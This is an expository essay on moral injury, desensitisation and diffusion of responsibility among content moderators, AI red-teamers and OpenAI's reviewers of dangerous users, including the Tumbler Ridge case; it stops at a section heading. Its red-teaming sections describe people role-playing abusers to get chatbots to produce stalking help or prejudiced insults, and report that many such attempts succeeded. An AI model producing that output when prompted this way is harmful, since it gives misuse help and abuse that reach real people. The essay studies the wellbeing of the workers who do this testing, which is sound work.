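Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. The term comes from work with American veterans of the Vietnam War, where the wrong was often a betrayal by a commander. Later researchers widened it to cover a soldier's own acts and failures.

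In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue that moral injury among people who enforce the rules of online platforms is especially acute for content moderators and data labellers, who may have to carry out decisions they think are wrong to keep their jobs. For example, a moderator might recognise a threat but have to leave it up because no rule covers it. Many reviewers also see people in danger whom they cannot help. Skeadas and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, so the number of moderators with a moral injury is unknown.

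In one respect, moral injury is the opposite of moral disengagement. Suppose two workers approve the same threat because the company's rule allows it. The disengaged worker feels fine, since the company wrote the rule, while the morally injured worker can't accept that excuse and feels ashamed or furious. An employer who looks only at their decisions could not tell them apart.

Morally injured and morally disengaged workers probably behave differently when they have some freedom. The injured worker has more reason to escalate a case, argue with a guideline, or resign. Companies that treat injured workers as troublesome may lose the people who still care whether decisions are right. However, a worker can also object to a policy so strongly that they stop applying it consistently.

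A moderator can be distressed without being morally injured. The Sama labeller who kept seeing a scene of abuse may have felt horror without feeling they had done wrong. A person can also move between moral injury and moral disengagement. Someone who feels guilty every evening has a strong motive to find an excuse, and Ogunfowora and colleagues found that disengaged workers could feel guilt after misconduct. A single survey might reach the same moderator before or after they came to believe the excuse.

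### Does numbness change decisions?

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows professional moderators of violent content and compares their exposure, burnout or time in the job with the accuracy of their decisions. Moderation companies could easily run one, since many already audit their moderators' decisions.

Numbness would matter most where a decision depends on how bad something feels. Suppose a moderator informally scores each post's severity from 0 to 10 and removes anything that scores 6 or more. Of 100 posts that break the rules, 70 score 7 or more, 20 score 6 and 10 score less, so the moderator removes 90. If months of exposure lower every score by one point and the threshold stays at 6, the 20 posts that scored 6 now score 5, and the moderator removes 70. The moderator would also wrongly remove fewer acceptable posts, so the change might not show up in overall accuracy.

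A moderator can apply a written test, such as whether a post threatens a named person, regardless of how they feel. Detailed guidelines may therefore keep the moderator's emotional state from affecting decisions.

Research on hate speech suggests that severity scores drift. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two nationally representative surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, with an experiment on 76. In the experiment, people who had just seen a series of hateful comments were less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets. In the surveys, people more frequently exposed to hate speech found it less offensive and were more prejudiced.

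None of these studies involved moderators applying a rule. Moderators also read hate speech to remove it, while ordinary users may read it as a sign of what others think is acceptable. The surveys can't show whether exposure or prejudice came first, since prejudiced people may seek out places where hate speech is common. The experiment avoids this problem, but it was small and measured only an immediate effect.

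Repetition can make other kinds of wrongdoing seem milder too. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent 607 people text messages with headlines about corporate misconduct. After 15 days, the participants judged the misconduct they had already read about to be less unethical than misconduct that was new to them. More repetitions generally made them more lenient. However, the participants saw the same headlines repeatedly, whereas moderators see different posts on the same few themes. It is unknown whether watching ten different beheading videos dulls a person's judgement as much as watching one video ten times.

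The best evidence from working moderators is about what they believe. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024) reports a field experiment by Lin, Garro and colleagues with 199 employees of a global moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. Seeing false claims at work made the moderators more likely to believe them. In a second experiment, asking moderators to consider a claim's accuracy when they first saw it eliminated the effect.

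Lin and colleagues showed that exposure at work can change what professional moderators believe about the material they review. A moderator who half believes a false claim may well be slower to remove it, though the experiments measured belief, not removals. The cause was familiarity, which makes almost any statement seem truer. This is hard to call moral disengagement, because people don't need to excuse an error they haven't noticed. The remedy was to ask moderators about accuracy, without appealing to their conscience.

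Trauma could also make moderators stricter. Gonzalez and Matias describe moderators of child abuse material who became hypervigilant around children and more distrustful of other people. Such a moderator might see a harmless family photograph as sinister and remove it. If some moderators grow numb and lenient while others grow fearful and strict, the average across the workforce could stay the same even though two moderators would decide the same case differently.

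Burnt-out doctors report worse care, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. Panagioti and colleagues (2018) pooled 47 studies with more than 42,000 physicians in *Association Between Physician Burnout and Patient Safety, Professionalism, and Patient Satisfaction*. Burnout was associated with roughly twice the odds of an incident that put a patient at risk. But the size of the link depended on how the incidents were reported, and exhausted doctors may judge their own mistakes more harshly. Making a serious mistake can also cause burnout.

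### Seeing less of a patient

Hospitals have the same problem, because their staff must be close enough to suffering to treat it but detached enough to return the next day. Some psychologists argue that health workers protect themselves through defensive dehumanisation, seeing patients as slightly less than fully human.

In *Defensive dehumanization in the medical practice* (2013), Vaes and Muratore asked health workers to imagine the suffering of a terminally ill patient and say which emotions the patient would feel. People readily ascribe some emotions, such as fear, to animals, but tend to reserve others, such as hope or remorse, for humans. Health workers who ascribed more of the human emotions to the patient had more symptoms of burnout, especially if they spent a lot of time in direct contact with patients.

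Trifiletti, Di Bernardo and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Patients Are Not Fully Human* (2014), but only among nurses who were strongly committed to their patients and their hospital. Among these nurses, those who saw patients as less human tended to have less stress. This is hard to explain if dehumanisation means not caring, because the nurses with the most to gain from distance seem to have been those who cared most to begin with.

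Both studies are correlational, so burnout may also have changed how health workers saw their patients. The dehumanisation they measured is mild. A nurse who doesn't dwell on a dying patient's regrets is far less morally disengaged than the executioners Bandura studied. Neither study measured effects on the patients' treatment, which is the result that would matter most for moderators.

One experiment did measure the quality of the work. At a radiology conference in 2008, Yehonatan Turner and colleagues reported attaching photographs of patients to the files of their CT scans. The radiologists said they felt more empathy. Three months later, they reread 81 scans in which they had spotted something unexpected, this time without the photographs, and failed to report about 80% of those findings.

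This large drop probably overstates how much distance from a patient reduces care, because the researchers had picked scans where the radiologists had already noticed something. Some of those findings must have been lucky catches that the same person would often miss on a second reading. Without a group that read the scans again with the photographs still attached, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from removing them. Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for these extra findings, either. If a face does make people look harder, it may do so mainly in the parts of a job that no checklist covers, which are also where Bandura's theory predicts that care will fade first.

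### Greyscale, blurring and HateBuffer

Some software deliberately distances reviewers from the content. Researchers can use it to test the effect of distance more directly, by adding the distance themselves and counting the reviewers' mistakes.

The mildest way to alter violent imagery for reviewers is to show it in greyscale, so that blood no longer looks red. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested this with people doing live content review in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019). They measured the reviewers' feelings before and after the change with the PANAS, a questionnaire in which people rate how strongly they feel a list of positive and negative emotions. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact of the work. The researchers also tracked the quality and speed of decisions, and the results didn't stop them from recommending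 greyscale as an easy change to make.

Reviewers were less happy with fully blurred images, which were hard to work with because a heavy blur hides what they need to see to make a decision. One weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that reviewers' moods may change for other reasons, such as an easier week or the novelty of the tool. However, the participants were real reviewers doing their own job, which is rare in this research.

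In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had Mechanical Turk workers moderate images using six interface designs and measured their accuracy, speed and emotional state. The interactive designs blurred each image at first and let workers uncover as much as they needed. These designs reduced the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate.

Al Emadi and Zaghouani are more doubtful in their literature review, and write that blurring cannot guarantee accurate decisions every time. Unblurred images can't either, and in this experiment the workers who could lift the blur did about as well as those who saw everything.

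Text is harder to soften than a picture, because changing the words can change the meaning. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that hides who a hateful comment targets and rewrites offensive expressions in milder language. Moderators can reveal the original wording. The researchers had 80 people moderate comments on a fictional news site, either with or without the tool, and then interviewed them.

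People who used HateBuffer rated the comments as less severe. They did not feel better or less tired than the control group, although the researchers had expected them to. In the interviews, however, they described the tool as a buffer that kept them from catching the commenters' emotions or getting used to their prejudices. The task may have been too short to tire anyone much, or people may have liked the idea of protection more than it helped them. The questionnaires deserve more weight than the interviews because the participants knew what the tool was meant to do.

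Participants using HateBuffer were no less accurate, and they caught a slightly larger share of the hateful comments (higher recall). Their severity scores fell, but their decisions did not become more lenient. This differs from the earlier example, where a moderator whose scores fell by a point would have let more posts through. The participants seem to have judged whether a comment was hateful separately from how bad it felt.

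That may not hold for every task. If a company wants labellers to score the severity of comments to train a model, a tool that makes comments seem milder will lead them to give milder scores. The model would learn from softened comments and then have to score the originals. Moderators who use severity to decide which cases to escalate first could have the same problem.

HateBuffer tests Bandura's theory unusually cleanly in one way. It hides the target of an insult, whose humanity is supposed to hold moderators to their standards, and softens the wording, which resembles euphemistic labelling. If that kind of distance were enough to stop participants from caring, they should have let more hate speech through. With 80 participants, the study could have missed a small increase, but there is no sign of a large one.

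People in Milgram's experiments resisted less when they were further from the victim, but an experimenter was urging them on. The people testing HateBuffer had nothing to gain from letting a hateful comment through, and they could always ask to see the original. Distance may do little harm when people want to get the answer right and can see the original material whenever they need to.

A target of 50 seconds per item could leave moderators no time to lift a blur or reveal the original words, and those who are behind may judge the softened version instead. The experiments on blurring and HateBuffer used people who had not spent months reviewing violent content. A tool that makes no difference to accuracy in one session might preserve it over a year by keeping moderators well.

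A moderation company could test whether distance from violent content or exposure to it makes moderators less careful. It could give the tool to a random half of its moderators for six months, set the same time limits for everyone, and mix the same gold questions into their work at the start and the end. Half of the gold questions should be borderline, because moderators can recognise obvious violence, such as a beheading, without much feeling. If the moderators with the tool did worse from the first week, distance itself would be reducing their care. If those without it started level and then fell behind, exposure to the content would be causing the decline.

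## Red-teamers who play the abuser

Unlike moderators, who read abuse that somebody else wrote, red-teamers have to think it up themselves and try to get a chatbot to join in. They succeed when the chatbot produces something harmful.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) divides red-teaming into three parts: taking on the character of someone who might misuse the model, such as a harasser or a trafficker, inventing a plan that person might follow, and judging whether the output is harmful. Some characters are ordinary users, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Preparing for a role can also be unpleasant. One tester in AURA, the 2023 study of content workers by Zhang and colleagues, read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk.

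Moral justification is built into this job. A red-teamer who asks a model for help with stalking can say "this makes the model safer" and may well be right, because nobody gets stalked and the company can fix the fault before a real stalker finds it. But if the red-teamer doesn't report the fault, or the company ignores the report, the red-teamer has written something vile without making any user safer.

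### Numbness or guilt?

Repeated role-play could dull a red-teamer's sense that an output is harmful. After months of asking for extreme cruelty, they may find a mildly cruel answer acceptable and not report it. Or their moral standards could stay active, in which case the work should leave them with guilt and distress.

The same person could experience both numbness and guilt, since numbness here concerns judgement rather than feelings. A red-teamer who feels guilty about writing abuse may avoid the worst requests and so miss the worst faults.

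*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest argument that red-teaming harms the people who do it. Pendse and colleagues reviewed research on other jobs that resemble parts of red-teaming and asked which of those jobs' safeguards would transfer, but they collected no new data from red-teamers. The harms they list include guilt, moral injury, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD.

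Pendse and colleagues' central claim is that taking an active part in something distressing does damage that watching it does not. They cite studies of American veterans which found that those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than others, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. They answer the objection that red-teamers kill no one and know they are talking to a machine by citing the virtual version of Milgram's experiment. Its participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. Those who communicated with her only by text also showed these signs, but to a lesser degree.

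That is fair evidence that pretending to hurt someone is stressful. But the text group still gave every shock, so we can infer little from their stress about what they were willing to do.

### Nine red-teamers in a survey

The direct evidence about red-teamers comes mostly from AURA and from a newspaper article by two people who had done the work. Only nine of the 67 people in AURA's survey did any red-teaming, and five of those nine also labelled data or moderated content. Six of the seven red-teamers interviewed also did other work. This makes it hard to tell which job caused a given symptom.

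AURA's most relevant finding is that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. This points to guilt rather than numbness, because someone who no longer applied their own standards to the work should be pleased to succeed. However, the finding is a summary of interviews, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many people felt this way.

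They later asked 14 content workers which of 11 challenges matched their experience. Moral injury was among the three with the least agreement. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is better evidence about moderators than about red-teamers.

Gillespie and colleagues also cite AURA when they warn of moral injury, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical research on how red-teaming affects people. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

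Some red-teamers seem to be fine. Pendse and colleagues note that participants in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. The red-teamers in AURA had less exposure than their colleagues, with a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours reviewing or generating content.

### Forty-five minutes of asking for insults

The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment by Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Many South Koreans look down on universities outside Seoul. Twenty students and graduates of these universities spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express prejudice against people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

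Their distress and negative mood rose sharply during the task, and they became more pessimistic about how others saw their group. Their self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend further support. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short.

Distress alone doesn't show that these people blamed themselves. Insults about your own group hurt to read whether or not you asked for them, and the study had no comparison group that only read the chatbots' answers. The interviews are more informative. One participant felt guilty about writing against their own values and about passing off other people's experiences as their own. Others were both hurt by an answer and proud of getting it.

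Many also believed that their discomfort would help make AI less prejudiced. Bandura expects moral justification to replace self-blame with pride, but here it seems to have helped people finish the task even though they still objected to what they were doing.

The experiment also suggests two ways a fault could go unreported without anyone becoming numb. Participants marked 14 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because they had asked for the stereotype so directly that they weren't sure the chatbot was to blame. A red-teamer who thinks "I made it say that" may leave a real fault out of the report. Some participants also labeled answers full of statistics as safe, even though the answers upset them, because they didn't want to judge by their feelings.

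### The evidence for numbness

The evidence for numbness is weaker. One person in AURA, who sometimes spent nearly a whole day on reports of toxic content, said that becoming hardened to it "can cloud" judgement. This person's work sounds more like moderation than red-teaming. Another felt hardened and hypersensitive at the same time. Both were describing themselves, and nobody checked whether their decisions had changed.

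If red-teamers do overlook harmful outputs, the cause may be more ordinary than moral disengagement. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of fields such as law, history and ethics, so they may not recognise a harm. Their instructions may also be vague. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some of the instructions don't define what counts as a harmful answer, while others define each category in detail.

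Guilt has better support than numbness, but only from a few interviews and one short session with volunteers. Numbness would take months to develop, and nobody seems to have followed red-teamers for that long. Having them score the same outputs at intervals would be a simple way to look for numbness.

### Distance can help find faults

Some red-teamers work from a prepared list of requests. One of them told Zhang and colleagues that the advantage was being able to think, "I didn't come up with this." Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility, here onto a list. It does no obvious harm if the red-teamer still reads each answer carefully, and it may spare them some guilt. But a list can only test for the problems its author thought of.

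Distance may also let people test more thoroughly. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 practitioners write characters, and a tool would then test a model from each character's point of view. The practitioners were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when writing as themselves than when writing about an invented person. One said that using "I" felt too close and added, "I kept pulling back."

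This reverses the usual worry about distance, since here closeness made people hold back from the job they were supposed to do. The evidence is slight, because Deng and colleagues recruited the practitioners through their own contacts and did not compare how many faults people found with each kind of character.

### What happens to a reported fault

The belief that red-teaming makes a model safer is justified only if the company acts on what red-teamers find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees included employees of technology companies, outside contractors and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

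Testing usually came after developers had finished the product, when acting on a serious finding would be expensive. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor found that the red team could interrupt the basic functions of a weather-prediction system. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

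An engineer at an online retailer said the company's policy was to do slightly more on AI safety than its least compliant competitor, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

These accounts come from individuals, and people who have clashed with their managers may be especially willing to talk. Ren and colleagues did not count how many of the reported faults the companies fixed. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many problems found through red-teaming have been dealt with, and no company seems to publish the figure.

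A red-teamer whose findings are never acted on has the same reason to take less care as the workers who knew their labels would be thrown away. Learning that the findings are ignored also removes the justification for writing abuse. Some red-teamers might leave or complain, while others might keep saying that the work makes the model safer after they have stopped believing it, which would be moral disengagement. None of the interviews shows this happening, and the contractors on the weather system seem to have cared about the flaw more than their managers did.

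Contractors who never hear what became of their reports can still assume that somebody used them. But the silence could still discourage these contractors, as it did the students whose worksheets nobody looked at. One red-teamer in AURA complained that people notice the work only when something goes wrong.

### Counting faults

Red-teaming exercises use very different incentives. Feffer and colleagues found fixed payments, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety. Their own experiments used AI agents as attackers, so they couldn't test how these incentives affect people.

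A bounty for each fault can reward red-teamers more for finding variations on known faults than for finding new kinds. Suppose the bounty is $50, and in one day a red-teamer can find either one new kind of fault or ten small variations on a known one. The variations would earn $500, compared with $50 for the new fault. A conscientious person might still look for the new fault, but would earn $450 less under the company's pay scheme.

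Counts of successful attempts can be misleading even when red-teamers aren't paid for each fault they find. Kim's participants received a fixed $38, yet many reused an approach that had worked and changed only the details. One person's eight attempts included five of the same general type. A company that added up the successes would overestimate how many different problems it had found.

Rewarding only new ideas has the opposite drawback, because nobody would find out if a known problem hadn't been fixed. A manager told one of the people interviewed by Ren and colleagues to use their imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed anything documented online.

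Other red-teamers had almost no room for imagination. At a social media company, four people checked an automated commenting system against a list of forbidden words, each responsible for part of the list. Their discussions did not go beyond the assigned words. Bandura worried about this kind of divided labour. All four could do their jobs correctly and still miss a cruel comment that contained none of the words.

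### Leaving the role

Actors have the most experience playing people they despise. Pendse and colleagues describe performers who had nightmares about their characters' traumas or began to mistake a character's thoughts for their own. To prevent this, theatres use debriefing, in which performers talk about how a role felt, and de-roling, in which they do something to remind themselves who they are outside the role.

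War photographers treat disturbing images somewhat like radiation and watch for signs of too large a dose, such as heavier drinking or doubts about the point of journalism. Some imagine putting on protective clothing before they look at the material. Pendse and colleagues also draw on therapists and social workers for the idea of a varied caseload, and on content moderators for the value of colleagues who understand the work.

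| Practice | What it could mean for a red-teamer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Debriefing | Talking with colleagues about how a role felt | Kim and colleagues provided a debriefing but took their last mood measurements before it |
| De-roling | Using a separate account for testing and logging out at the end | Comes from theatre, with no known test on red-teamers |
| Rotation | Moving between different kinds of harm | Advice for social workers, with no known test on red-teamers |
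| Peer support | Having experienced colleagues to turn to | Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, which is only a correlation |
| Feedback | Learning which safety features came from one's reports | Moderators say it motivates them |
| Right to refuse | Declining a topic or stopping early | One of Kim's participants stopped ten minutes early, but nobody has tested the effect on distress or care |

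We shouldn't assume that debriefing helps just because it sounds kind. A 2002 Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues of trials with people who had been through traumatic events found no evidence that a single session of individual debriefing prevented PTSD. In one trial, people who were debriefed had a greater risk of PTSD a year later. Regular conversations among colleagues are different from a single debriefing session and need to be tested separately.

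Offering therapy doesn't show that workers are well. When nobody used the on-call therapists at a public red-teaming event, the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may avoid therapists for other reasons, including stigma and fear for their jobs. In AURA, five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support. Of the other four, one did not feel affected enough to need it, and another said that the sessions weren't open to outside contractors.

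Several of these safeguards resemble Bandura's mechanisms. De-roling encourages red-teamers to regard the abuser as someone else. Pendse and colleagues also suggest that red-teamers try to think of the work as playful, which is a euphemism when the work is writing racist abuse, or as bearing witness to harms that AI could cause.

That may be acceptable while the red-teamer is in character, but the same person often has to judge the answer a minute later. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, for example, both provoked the model and assessed what it wrote. Some exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues give these jobs to different people. A judge who didn't write the request has no reason to feel responsible for the reply, and hasn't just been thinking like a harasser. The company would still have to make sure that the judge checks the replies carefully, since sharing a task can make people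 less careful.

The right to refuse is hard to arrange, because employees may not be able to turn down a request from their own company and volunteers depend on what the organisers allow. Refusal can also shift the burden to someone else. At the online retailer, men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over the task. If everyone who objects can leave, the people who stay may be those who feel the least and those who can't risk objecting.

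## OpenAI's reviewers and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

Some reviewers at OpenAI read conversations with users who may be dangerous, and can recommend telling the police. They do a different job from red-teamers, who only pretend to be dangerous users, and from the contractors who rate ordinary conversations.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. About a dozen employees had discussed the account, and some reportedly urged the company to contact the police, which suggests that they did not all leave the responsibility to somebody else.

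### What staff saw and who decided

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives the fullest account of the debate, citing unnamed people familiar with it. In June 2025, the future attacker described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged them. Some employees thought the scenarios might signal real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

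O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed the outline of these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, explaining that human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

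Accounts differ on who made the decision. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the Journal's report, the dozen employees decided among themselves not to alert anyone. The difference matters because colleagues who decide together can each feel that the decision was mostly someone else's, while staff whose leaders overrule them took no part in it. The Journal's version deserves more weight because its reporters spoke to the sources.

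Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in 41 cases. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some of the lawsuits also allege that the public relations team overruled the safety staff. OpenAI calls this false (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part. The statement Bond quotes does not name the person who made the decision.

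It is also unclear how alarming the conversations were. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called them "explicit, flagged threats" when it hired lawyers in California, while the Journal's sources described violent scenarios. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI tried and failed to keep the logs out of public view. The company is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

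### How a case reaches the police now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process:

1. Software flags an account or conversation that may break the rules or indicate a risk of harm.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
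3. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the company finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

The wording of the threshold has changed little, but OpenAI says it now applies the criteria more flexibly and can see a risk even if a user doesn't mention a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

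OpenAI's letter doesn't make clear when the criteria changed. In it, the company says it began working with outside experts "several months ago", which could mean before the attack. Global News asked for the date but had no answer when it reported on the letter. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI might have identified the danger by reopening old cases. According to Osman (2026), the minister asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him this was under way.

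Someone who closes a case under one set of criteria may have no reason to think of it when the criteria change. Unless the company assigns a particular person to recheck closed cases, everyone can do their work properly and nobody will look at the account again.

### Students who heard a seizure

The best-known evidence that people hold back when others could act is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. They put students at New York University in separate rooms to talk about college life over an intercom. During the conversation, the researchers played a recording of a supposed participant choking, stammering and asking for help with a seizure. They measured whether and how quickly each student reported it.

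| Who else the student thought could hear | Students tested | Reported it before the seizure ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One other person | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four other people | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others.

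These students do not seem to have switched off their moral standards. Many of those who had not reported the seizure were trembling or had sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still torn over whether to help. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore delay people who care a great deal.

Each student was less likely to help in a larger group, but that doesn't mean the victim was. If five real listeners had each had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is

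$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%$$

That is almost the same as the 85% chance with a single listener. The extra people would have made up for each one's hesitation.

In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. One likely reason is that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly. It is unclear how far the weaker effect applies to OpenAI's reviewers, because the possible harm was extreme but the signs of it were ambiguous, and the reviewers themselves were safe.

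In a 2020 paper, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. This is compatible with the seizure experiment, since a larger crowd can be more likely to include someone who helps even if each person in it is more hesitant.

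### Somebody did speak up

As on most of those streets, somebody at OpenAI tried to help. If the Journal's account is right, several employees noticed the danger, took it seriously and pressed their leaders to act, so their moral standards were clearly active.

The employees also knew more than the students about what others had done. Darley and Latané's intercom let only one person speak at a time, so the students couldn't discuss the seizure or find out whether anybody had reported it. OpenAI's employees knew that colleagues were worried and that the company had not yet called the police, so none of them could reasonably assume that somebody else already had.

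A bystander on the street can also step between two people without asking permission, whereas an employee who recommends a referral has to persuade whoever is authorised to make it. In the street conflicts that Philpot and colleagues studied, more bystanders made it more likely that somebody would intervene. But if all of a company's reports go through the same decision-maker, ten worried reviewers may achieve no more than one once that person has said no.

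Diffusion of responsibility may still have affected some of those involved. The Journal does not report how many of the dozen wanted to call the police, disagreed or kept quiet. Any who kept quiet may have been relying on their more outspoken colleagues. The leaders may also have shared the decision in a way that left none of them feeling fully responsible. There is no evidence for either possibility, and the involvement of a dozen people isn't enough to establish one.

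An employee could in principle have called the police despite the leaders' decision, but that would have meant disclosing a user's private conversations and probably losing their job. An employee who thought "I've told them, and now it's their decision" was handing responsibility to a superior, but was also right about who had the authority. It would be harsh to call this moral disengagement in someone who had just argued for the opposite decision. If some of these employees have felt guilty since the attack, moral injury would be a better description.

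### A thousand false alarms

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. A company under criticism has an incentive to offer such an explanation, but the problem is real, because very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that software flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that 10 of them belong to people who will carry out an attack. Reviewers recommend telling the police about 90% of the future attackers and only 1% of everybody else. The chance that a reported user is a future attacker is then

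$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.9\%$$

The company would report 9 future attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, even though its reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless accounts. The table compares this with two stricter policies, again using invented rates.

| Policy | Share of attackers reported | Share of others reported | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | False alarms |
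|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Stricter | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Strictest | 20% | 0.01% | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Moving from the stricter policy to the broad one means reporting four more attackers and 900 more harmless people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the police could prevent and on what happens to the 900. A chance of preventing a shooting justifies a short conversation at the door, but armed officers at the home of someone in a mental health crisis could cause a death. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expected a police visit, and some of them may have nobody else to tell.

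A conscientious person can refuse to report an account. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist responded to the case in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), arguing for openness about how AI companies handle such accounts instead of more reports to the police.

However, the example describes all flagged accounts, and the Tumbler Ridge account had worried several members of staff. Future attackers should be much more common among such accounts. Suppose that one in 100 of the accounts that staff debate at length belongs to a future attacker, and that staff urge referring 90% of those to the police and 10% of the rest. About one in twelve of the accounts they urge referring would then belong to a future attacker. Most people would probably want the police to know about a one-in-twelve chance of a shooting.

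The police may also have information that the company lacks. According to the Journal, officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, and the police didn't know about the conversations. The police can combine a report with what they already know, so a company doesn't have to be sure that a user is dangerous before reporting them. This is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold in cases that divide the staff.

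### Judging the decision without knowing the ending

The provincial government says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). (The RCMP is Canada's federal police force, which also polices Tumbler Ridge.) A call could have prevented the attack, but nobody can know whether it would have. The police already knew about the attacker's mental health and her access to guns, and had not been able to stop her. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with helping her plan the attack, and allege that the two discussed preparations from November 2025, five months after OpenAI's reviewers had read her conversations.

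Everyone who reads those conversations now knows that the attack followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely beforehand than people who don't. Knowing the outcome could also distort employees' memories of the debate. An employee who had mild doubts in June 2025 may sincerely remember giving a clear warning, and one who argued against calling the police has little reason to tell a reporter.

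A fairer assessment would mix the attacker's conversations with those of other users whom the software flagged in the same month and who are not known to have attacked anyone. Experienced reviewers who hadn't heard of the case would then decide which accounts to refer. If nearly all of them picked the attacker's account and few others, OpenAI's decision would be hard to defend. If they also picked hundreds of harmless users, the decision would look more like a reasonable judgement with a terrible outcome.

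### When a threshold becomes an excuse

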